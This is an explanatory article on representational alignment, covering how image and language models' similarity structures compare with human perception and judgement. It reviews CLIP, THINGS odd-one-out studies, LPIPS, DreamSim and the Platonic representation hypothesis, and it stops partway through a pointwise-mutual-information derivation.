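# Why models trained on large amounts of natural data learn representations that align with human perception and judgement

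## What it means for a model's representations to match human judgement

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a neural network and a group of people, treat the same things as similar or different. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning study it. Much of the current interest comes from the observation that computer vision networks trained on millions or billions of pictures tend to place photographs of cats near photographs of dogs and far from photographs of furniture. This is roughly how people would arrange them, although most of these networks received no human ratings of similarity.

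Models' representations match human judgement only partially, and researchers dispute why they match at all. One explanation is that good learners, whether brains or networks, come to represent the same structure in the world. Another is that natural images shaped human vision in the same way that they shape the networks. The training data may also already contain human judgement, since people wrote the captions and chose what to photograph. Sceptics add that the usual measures exaggerate the agreement.

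In AI safety, "alignment" more often means value alignment, which is when a system acts on what people value. A network can have representational alignment without value alignment.

### Representations and similarity structure

An image network turns a picture, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, which is the network's representation, or embedding, of the picture. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so a collection of pictures becomes a cloud of points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that assigns a vector to each input.

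The usual yardstick for how near two points lie is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the value. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

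Computing this for every pair of pictures gives a table of the similarity structure, meaning which pictures lie near one another and which lie far apart. For 1,854 pictures, the table covers 1,717,731 distinct pairs. It does not record the coordinates themselves, and rotating all the points together leaves every entry unchanged.

That loss of detail makes a comparison with people possible. Nobody knows which brain cell or mental quality corresponds to a given number in a network's list, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that comparing tables of distances removes the need to know. People only have to say which things seem alike to them, and their answers can be put in a similar table. The method assumes that human similarity behaves like distance in a space. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected this assumption in 1977, as *Context Sensitivity Improves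 Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts.

### How the networks learn

The best-known image-text model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

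CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks whose outputs live in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Of these $N \times N$ combinations, $N$ are real pairs and $N^2 - N$ are mismatches. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that real pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart. With $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the vector of its caption, the quantity that training reduces is

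$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to image $i$'s own caption among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to caption $i$'s own image among all the images. If the encoders give every candidate the same similarity, each fraction is $1/N$ and the loss is high. As the fractions for the real pairs approach 1, the loss approaches zero. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and CLIP learns its value during training.

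Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the words of each caption. Training it to match images with captions instead was about four times as efficient, measured by how quickly the network learned to recognise the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

No term in this formula compares two images. If CLIP places an image of a cat near an image of a dog, this is a by-product of matching each image to its text.

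Self-supervised training uses no text. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. In a batch of $N$ photographs, the two versions of one photograph form the matching pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ versions serve as mismatches. The loss has the same form as CLIP's. The colour distortion matters a good deal because two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution. Without it, a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about what the picture shows.

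SimCLR's loss treats two separate photographs of cats as a mismatch, just as it treats a photograph of a cat and one of a candelabra. Because the loss doesn't explicitly reward grouping cats, any tendency of the model to represent them similarly must have another cause.

Both approaches have since grown. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised model from Meta that learned mainly from 1.689 billion images, which an automatic procedure selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The model trains without captions or explicit mismatches. One copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly changing second copy that receives a different crop of the same image. Further terms in the loss train it to predict the representations of hidden patches and to spread the representations of the images in a batch evenly through the space. The paper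 also reports that the largest recent CLIP-style image-text model used 86 billion training samples.

### How researchers measure what people find similar

The oldest method is the rating scale, where people see two items and rate how alike they are, say from 1 to 7. It is simple but slow, because a set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which means 45 ratings for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, add that a person's sense of the scale may drift over a long session, because earlier answers are out of sight.

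Their alternative is the multi-arrangement task. A participant drags small pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem. Each move expresses a judgement about many pairs at once. A flat screen has only two dimensions, so the participant then arranges further subsets of the pictures. An algorithm picks these subsets to spread out items that were crowded together the first time. If all the faces landed in one corner, for example, a later round can give them the whole screen. The computer combines the rounds into one table of dissimilarities.

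In the odd-one-out task, or triplet task, a participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't have to interpret a rating scale, so two people who would use a seven-point scale differently can still give comparable answers. The third picture also provides context for judging how similar the other two are. A cat and a dog obviously belong together when the third picture is a candelabra, but perhaps less obviously when it is a wolf.

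These three methods mostly concern differences between objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) studied finer visual differences in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They distorted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in two ways, for example by blurring it and by adding noise, and made people choose which version was closer to the original. They kept the patches small so that the meaning of the scene would have little influence. They collected about 484,000 of these forced choices, which took people about three seconds each. A second test, in which people said whether two patches were the same or different, added 28,800 answers.

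### The THINGS data

Most of the large comparisons between networks and people use THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 categories of nameable object, from animals and food to tools and vehicles. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements on these categories from 12,340 people recruited online. Some papers use fewer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) draws on the public training and validation files, which hold 4,578,093 triplets, and older papers use a first release of 1.46 million. Even the full set covers only a small fraction of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects. The categories also follow American English vocabulary, which may bias the selection.

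Random guessing gives the human answer a third of the time. The upper limit is well short of 100%, because people disagree. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an easy triplet (cat, dog and candelabra) and one with no obvious answer (knife, table and candelabra). To find the limit, the THINGS researchers showed many people the same 1,000 triplets and averaged the share who gave the most common answer to each. The result, 67.22%, is the noise ceiling, which is the best score a model can get if it gives the same answer for everyone. Later rounds gave 67.7% and 68.7%. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure slightly overstates the limit, because it always counts the most common answer in the sample, which may be the most common only by chance.

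A score of 50% is therefore better than it looks. It lies about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

The disagreement is largely between people. When people saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. Memory may explain some of this consistency, so 86% is an upper bound, but it suggests that individuals have fairly stable views, which averaging over thousands of participants hides. Hebart and colleagues also fitted a 66-dimensional space directly to the judgements, without any image network, and it predicted new answers with 64.1% accuracy. Points in a space can evidently describe most of what is predictable in these data.

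### One triplet, worked through

Suppose a network's representations give these cosine similarities: cat and dog 0.8, cat and candelabra 0.2, dog and candelabra 0.3. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the remaining item, the candelabra, is the network's odd one out. If the human participant also chose the candelabra, the network's choice counts as correct. The network's zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is the proportion of all triplets on which its choice matches the human one. "Zero-shot" means that nobody has adjusted the representations to human answers.

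Some analyses need a probability as well as a choice. They use the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each similarity and divides by the sum:

$$p(\text{candelabra})=\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{0.2}+e^{0.3}}=\frac{2.23}{2.23+1.22+1.35}\approx 0.46$$

The cat gets about 0.28 and the dog about 0.25. The spread of these probabilities depends on an arbitrary scale, so they can be close together even though the triplet is easy. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.1 before applying the softmax raises the candelabra's probability to 0.99 without changing the choice. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tune each model's temperature until its simulated answers are as variable as those of real participants. They put the noise ceiling set by that variability at 67.8%.

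### Comparing the two structures

Neither zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy nor representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves fitting anything to human data. RSA correlates the network's pairwise similarities for a set of items with people's similarities for the same items. This is often a rank correlation, which measures only how well the network and people agree on the order of the pairs from most to least similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues used RSA for human data from multi-arrangement tasks.

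A linear probe keeps the network frozen and fits a linear map on top of it, a matrix $W$ that stretches, shrinks and mixes the dimensions of the space. Chen and colleagues fitted such a map to ImageNet labels to see how well categories could be predicted from SimCLR's representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted theirs to human triplets, choosing the $W$ that made the participants' answers most probable under the softmax, and then tested it on objects not used in the fitting. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, a square $W$ has a million entries. A good score after probing means that the human structure can be recovered from the representation, which is a weaker claim than that the representation already has that structure.

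An encoding score measures how well a model's representations predict brain recordings. Functional MRI, for example, tracks activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, while a volunteer looks at pictures. For each voxel, the researcher fits a weighted sum of the model's numbers to the response, then tests how well it predicts responses to new pictures. The weights come from human data, so this too is a fitted measure. The predictors do not have to come from a neural network. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses dimensions learned from the THINGS judgements to predict the brain responses of three volunteers.

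The mutual nearest-neighbour score mostly serves to compare one network with another. For each item $i$, take the set $S_f(i)$ of its $k$ closest neighbours in one space and the set $S_g(i)$ in the other, and compute the share they have in common:

$$m(i)=\frac{1}{k}\,\lvert S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)\rvert$$

The score is the average over all items. It has no fitted parameters, but the researcher must choose $k$. With $k=10$ and 1,000 images, a setting that Huh and colleagues use, an item with three shared neighbours scores 0.3, while two unrelated spaces would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The score ignores distant pairs by design. Huh and colleagues remark that the distance between an orange and Bill Gates, for example, may not be critical.

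Fitted measures usually give higher numbers than unfitted ones, and how much of the increase reflects a real likeness is contested.

### Perception, judgement and value

"Human-like" can refer to perception, to judgement or to value, and evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others.

Perception concerns which images a person can tell apart. Zhang and colleagues tested it by showing people two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asking whether they were the same. This question has a correct answer, unlike their forced-choice test of similarity, which lets people decide which kind of similarity to attend to. For example, a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. A network matches human perception if changes that people miss barely alter its representation and changes that they notice alter it more.

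Judgement concerns which things go together. Someone who can see every difference between a cat and a dog will still group them together rather than with the candelabra. Even within a single field of research, the representations that best match perception can differ from those that best match judgement. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the middle layers of small networks best fit human perception of distorted images, while the final layers best fit the odd-one-out answers.

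Values concern which outcomes a person prefers. Most people would save a cat from a house fire before a candelabra, but no number of odd-one-out answers would reveal that preference. A similarity table shows how far apart items are, not which ones are better. Two agents could therefore agree exactly on how different a rescue is from an act of neglect and still prefer opposite outcomes.

The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) treats behavioural alignment and value alignment as separate topics. It cautions that models with representations closer to people's do not always behave more like people or perform better. In one experiment it cites, networks with representations very similar to people's and networks with very different ones both learned new tasks from a few examples better than the networks in between.

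## How close the match is

How closely a network matches people depends on what they are judging. When people choose which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original, an ordinary image classifier agrees with them nearly as often as a second person does, within about five percentage points. Agreement is weaker on which objects belong together, and it varies a good deal with the method the researcher uses to derive a choice from the network.

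### Distorted images

Zhang and colleagues used their forced-choice data to compare networks with the formulas that engineers had long used to measure image damage. To get a distance from a network, they passed both patches through it and took the outputs of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. They scaled every vector to unit length and averaged the squared differences:

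$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert \hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw}$ are the scaled vectors of the original and distorted patches at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid. The network's answer is the distorted patch with the smaller distance.

People disagree about many patches, so an answer's score is the fraction of people who gave it. If four people out of five pick the blurred patch, a network that picks it scores 0.8. Another person, who would pick it with probability 0.8, scores $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ on average. Over the whole test, a person averages 73.9% and guessing averages 50%. A measure that always picked the majority answer would score higher than a single person. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar,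 Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to estimate the maximum score at about 80%.

The table combines the two papers' results on these patches. The figures for the ResNets, EfficientNet-B5 and the untrained network come from Kumar and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source of the distance | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| SSIM, a hand-designed formula | 63.1 |
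| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 63.2 |
| FSIM, a hand-designed formula | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 |
| VGG | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 68.6 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 |
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-6, best version | 70.2 |
| Another person | 73.9 |

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, closes slightly more than half of the gap between the pixel-by-pixel formula and a second person. The older formulas miss blur, for example, which changes each pixel only a little but which people notice at once. The networks are more sensitive to blur than those formulas are. Most of the improvement comes from training, since the untrained network barely beats FSIM. Networks trained without labels, either to reassemble shuffled pieces of a picture or to predict some colour channels from others, did about as well as the classifiers.

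Zhang and colleagues also used the human choices to fit a weight to each channel of the networks' layers, only 1,472 weights for VGG. The result, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), became a standard tool. The fitted weights raised the three classifiers' scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing software, such as programs that sharpen video or colour black-and-white pictures. Retraining a whole network on the human choices improved its scores on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but lowered them on the outputs of real software.

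### Better classifiers, worse perception

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better a network is at recognising objects, the better it models human perception of similarity. Across the networks they compared, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64.

Among weak image classifiers, more accurate networks match human judgements of image similarity more closely, but this doesn't hold for stronger ones. Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet, varying their depth, width, length of training and other settings. They gave each network a perceptual score for how well it matched human judgements. With ResNets, a family of networks named by their number of layers, the score rises up to six layers and then falls. ResNet-200 is 45 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-3 at naming objects, but the two have about the same perceptual score. Past the peak, the correlation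 between classification accuracy and perceptual score is −0.84.

Within a single training run, the perceptual scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 also peak in the first few passes through the training images, then decline as classification keeps improving. The highest score in the study, 70.2%, came from a ResNet-6 that stopped training early and had its outputs averaged over the image before the comparison. This equals the best score that Zhang and colleagues got by training a network directly on the human choices, although the ResNet-6 was not trained on any human choices.

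Nobody has a good explanation for this decline. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that strong classifiers score lower because they learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what an object is. They measured how much farther each network placed the patch that people found less similar, and this margin did not track the perceptual score. They also could not trace the decline to a bad choice of layers, the large number of ImageNet categories or reliance on fine detail.

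The decline is small, and all the standard classifiers in the study still beat the hand-designed formulas, so the earlier finding holds. But progress in object recognition since about 2014 has not brought networks closer to people on this test, which is a problem for any theory that says better learners always become more human-like.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether judging image distortions requires a deep network. Its measure, LASI, compares images using linear prediction instead. If such a simple method can predict how people judge distortions, then a network's agreement with those judgements is weak evidence that it perceives as people do.

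### Image metrics in 2025 and 2026

LPIPS is still widely used, according to *CLPIPS* (2026). Its best-known successor is DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023. They created pictures with image generators, collected human judgements of which ones looked alike, and adjusted pretrained networks such as CLIP to fit those judgements. According to *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026), DreamSim mainly measures intermediate differences, such as those in pose, perspective and style. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that DreamSim also penalises damage to prominent objects more than damage to the background.

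DreamSim usually matches human judgements better than LPIPS does. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) describes a test with 10,000 pairs of image crops for each method of imitating textures. People see two crops of the same real texture as more similar than a real crop and a synthetic imitation. DreamSim reproduced this order more consistently than LPIPS or a third metric, DISTS.

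General-purpose models now match human judgements of similarity better than LPIPS or DreamSim. In July 2026, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* reported an odd-one-out test on which LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time, DreamSim 50.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 57.6% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.0%. A smaller model built for the task reached 65.0%, but the test data were similar to its training data. On two-way choices between the outputs of image-generating software, LPIPS scored 69.5%, DreamSim 72.9%, Gemini 76.1% and GPT-5.4 77.9%.

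Some of that gap may come from leaving the kind of similarity unspecified, rather than from the representation. The new model takes a text prompt, so a user can specify the sense of similarity that matters. LPIPS and DreamSim give a pair of images the same score whichever sense the user has in mind. *CLPIPS* makes the same criticism of LPIPS, whose score doesn't adjust to whether someone cares more about colour, composition or style. It cites evidence that existing metrics agree only moderately with how people rank AI-generated versions of an image.

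### Objects: the score depends on the reading

Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths were early to compare networks with people on whole objects, in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They asked how well a network's representation captures human similarity judgements, and whether transforming it would give a better model of the human representation. Researchers have since reported results with and without such a transformation, and the difference between them is large.

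In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested six pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on the THINGS odd-one-out task. The final layers' choices matched people's on only 34.5% to 41.8% of triplets, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A linear map fitted to human answers added 13.7 percentage points on average. With such a map, the best models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested reach 60% to 61.5%, not far below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

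The match also depends on the layer. In all six transformers, the middle layers matched people more closely than the last layer did. Further training on ImageNet labels raised the final-layer scores of two of them by 6.6 and 10.0 points and lowered those of two others by 7.4 and 6.4. A low final-layer score may therefore reflect the task that layer was trained for more than what the network has learned.

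### What a vision network and people have in common

A single score also cannot show what a network and people agree about. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving a network the same odd-one-out task as human participants. They used the next-to-last layer of VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to pick the odd one out in 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then applied the same method to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones, looking in each case for a small set of dimensions that predict the choices. The objects' weights on these dimensions cannot be negative, and most are zero, so each dimension tends to pick out one property, such as being food or being round.

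The method found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The similarity structures they imply correlate at 0.55. Some pairs of dimensions correlate much more strongly, at up to 0.80. The agreement is spread across many dimensions, and 40 of the network's were needed to account for 95% of what the two structures share.

Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, then judged whether each dimension was visual (green, stringy), semantic (related to food or technology) or a mixture. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in one of them, CLIP.

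Even dimensions that seem to match can differ. One of the network's dimensions seems to represent animals, because pictures of animals score highest on it, but some animals score very low, while cages and mesh score high. The dimension may partly reflect textures and backgrounds that often appear with animals. In many triplets, the network and people chose the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions.

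A more encouraging follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, breaks down 162 vision networks in a similar way to find which dimensions recur across them. Raters called 80% of the most widely shared dimensions semantic or mixed, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices and the other half 37%. The dimensions that networks share with one another thus tend to match human judgement better. But the less shared dimensions contribute just as much to each network's similarity structure, which helps to explain why the overall match is only moderate.

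### What language models and people have in common

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two chatbots that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each answered the same 4.7 million triplets as the human participants.

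The researchers derived 66 dimensions from each set of answers. These predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's own held-out choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. The percentages show that the models' answers are orderly, but they do not measure how often the models agree with people.

Of the 66 dimensions in each model, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Some human dimensions, including red, white, black and tubular, had no counterpart in the models. The models split categories more finely than people, with separate dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. Fewer dimensions per object were also enough to explain the models' choices. Three to eight explained nearly all of GPT-3.5's predictable choices, compared with seven to thirteen for people's.

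People rely on meaning more than VGG-16 does and on appearance more than the language models do. The two studies used different raters, so their proportions of visual and semantic dimensions are not strictly comparable, but the direction of the difference is clear in each.

Du and colleagues also compared the models' dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs, using dimensions derived from human judgements as a benchmark. When they compared similarity structures region by region across the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85%. On encoding scores, GPT-3.5's dimensions did 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly matched them. The match with brain activity was strongest in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025)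 also reports that concepts learned from text alone predict human judgements and align with brain activity.

Here too, the result depends on how similarity is measured. Du and colleagues obtained the similarity structure of 48 objects from Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model, in two ways. The structure based on the model's odd-one-out choices correlated with the human one at 0.70, while the structure based on cosine similarities between its internal image representations correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49, respectively.

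Human similarity judgements also seem to be more consistent across words and pictures than GPT-4o's. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's similarity ratings of object names correlated at 0.73 with distances derived from other people's judgements of photographs. GPT-4o's ratings of names correlated with its own ratings of pictures at only 0.48 for one picture set and 0.53 for another. The human and GPT-4o figures are not fully comparable, because the human distances come from a model fitted to a very large number of judgements.

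### Several quantities under one name

In all these tests, people judge how similar things are. *Evaluating alignment between human and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks generalise from examples as people do. In one task, 91 participants delivered gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. For example, one dinosaur might like metallic things and the other everything else. Participants saw a new THINGS photograph on each of 120 trials and had to learn the dinosaurs' tastes only from being told whether they were right. In a second task, 82 participants chose between two pictures to earn points. Each picture's points depended on how metallic, food-like or animal-like it was.

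The researchers then gave the same sequence of pictures to 86 pretrained networks. Before each trial they fitted a simple linear model to the network's representations of the earlier pictures and their outcomes, and used it to predict the participant's next choice. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gives low probability to what the participant did. A score of zero means that the network predicts no better than chance. All but one of the networks beat chance, and versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Several predicted people's choices better than the very features that the researchers had used to write the rules, perhaps because they made some of the same mistakes as people.

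Demircan and colleagues also checked whether the networks that did well on this task did well on older tests of human-likeness. The correlation with THINGS odd-one-out accuracy was 0.54, or 0.61 after a linear probe. Agreement was most likely in this comparison, because the task's hidden rules came from dimensions fitted to THINGS judgements. The correlation was only 0.35 for the similarity judgements that Peterson and colleagues had collected, and there was no correlation for the two-way choices used to train DreamSim.

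The last comparison used ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of an image matter to people when they recognise an object. Networks that relied on the same parts of the image as people tended to be worse at predicting how people learn (correlation −0.48). The researchers suggest that agreement with people about pixels may conflict with agreement about meaning.

"Human alignment" thus refers to several quantities, and a network can score high on one and low on another. Deliberately raising one doesn't reliably raise the others. Demircan and colleagues tested three families of networks that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like, and none improved consistently on the learning tasks. DreamSim's training on human similarity judgements made the match worse.

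## The view that good learners converge on the structure of the world

The most ambitious explanation of the match is that there is one best way to represent the world, and that good learners of every kind approach it. Huh and colleagues call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows because each is a partial record of the same events. The hypothesis is that as networks with different architectures, objectives and data grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of those events, meaning a representation of which ones tend to occur together.

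This view holds that strong models come to resemble one another, and that what they share reflects the world rather than, say, a tendency common to all neural networks. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, while most of the mathematics concerns the second.

### Three pressures towards one solution

The first pressure toward convergence comes from having many tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from candelabras could rely on fur, shininess or the number of legs, and two such networks might have little in common. If it must also tell cats from dogs and sleeping cats from waking ones, most of those representations fail. Huh and colleagues argue that every training example and every task adds a constraint, so fewer representations can handle a thousand tasks than ten. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves many tasks, since the answer may depend on knowledge of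 chess in one sentence and of cooking in the next. Huh and colleagues don't expect convergence between narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane.

The second pressure toward convergence is capacity. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective. Small networks can only approximate it, and two small networks of different designs may differ from it in different ways. A larger network can express more functions, so the optimum is more likely to be among them. This argument assumes that there is a single optimum and that training finds it. If two objectives have different optima, extra capacity could lead networks trained on them to different representations.

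Two networks with identical outputs might still compute them differently. A network with a billion parameters could detect dogs by some needlessly complicated method that no other network uses. The third pressure, simplicity bias, is supposed to prevent this. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data. Engineers encourage this with penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but it also happens without any penalty. Huh and colleagues expect the tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

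Theoretical work gives the third pressure mixed support. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them. It proves that two such networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data, learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation, if both are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small corrections from random batches of data. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property, so in this case the convergence comes from the training method and not merely from reaching an optimum.

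However, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, breaks the agreement, according to a theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, weight decay instead makes separate training runs agree when they would otherwise differ. Weight decay can evidently help or hinder convergence depending on the model, and practical networks are not linear in any case.

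### Evidence from vision and language models

Huh and colleagues tested the first claim on 78 vision models. They measured each model's competence by fitting linear probes for 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score that any of the 78 achieved. They compared the models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. The weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

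The hypothesis predicts this trend, but the mix of models makes its cause hard to identify. Of the 78 models, 56 were small or medium-sized networks trained on various realistic and synthetic image collections. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on the tasks and also have unusual nearest neighbours. Some of the trend may therefore reflect differences in training data rather than in competence.

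The comparison of images with text is more striking, because most of these models had learned from only one of the two. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured how often images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision models. CLIP matched the language models best, but it had learned from captions, so its score is not evidence of independent convergence. Further training on ImageNet labels lowered CLIP's score.

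The highest scores reached about 0.16 out of 1. On average, between one and two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Chance alone would give about 0.1, or slightly more because the researchers kept the best pair of layers. The agreement is far above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or major differences that still need explaining. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later corrected such scores for chance and narrowed the claim to local neighbourhoods.

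Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, looked for convergence in networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They trained copies of one predictor on top of several frozen image encoders, in environments such as a maze and a simulated rope. In most environments, predictors built on transformer encoders shared more neighbours as training went on. The predictor built on a ResNet, an older convolutional design, did not converge with them. It was also by far the worst at planning, succeeding on 26% of trials in a pushing task where the best models reached 90%. The result could mean that architecture limits convergence, but a defender of the hypothesis could attribute it to the ResNet version being a weak learner.

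### Why image and text models could agree

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the three pressures explain why shared structure might increase, but not why any exists in the first place. Huh and colleagues have a separate argument for that, a proof that in an idealised world, networks trained on images and networks trained on text must learn the same similarities.

The world in the proof is a sequence of separate events. Two observations co-occur if they fall close together in time. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn co-occurring pair is $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ the overall probability of $a$. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

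$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would if they were independent, zero if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often.

Now give a contrastive learner a stream of pairs. A fraction $p$ are real co-occurring pairs, and the rest combine two observations drawn independently. For any pair, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is real:

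$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{random}\mid a,b)}=\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is $\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)$ plus $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the same for every pair. The training loss is lowest when the learner's score for each pair equals the log odds. A contrastive learner's score is the inner product of the two representations, which is the top line of the cosine formula. At the optimum, therefore,

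$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c$$

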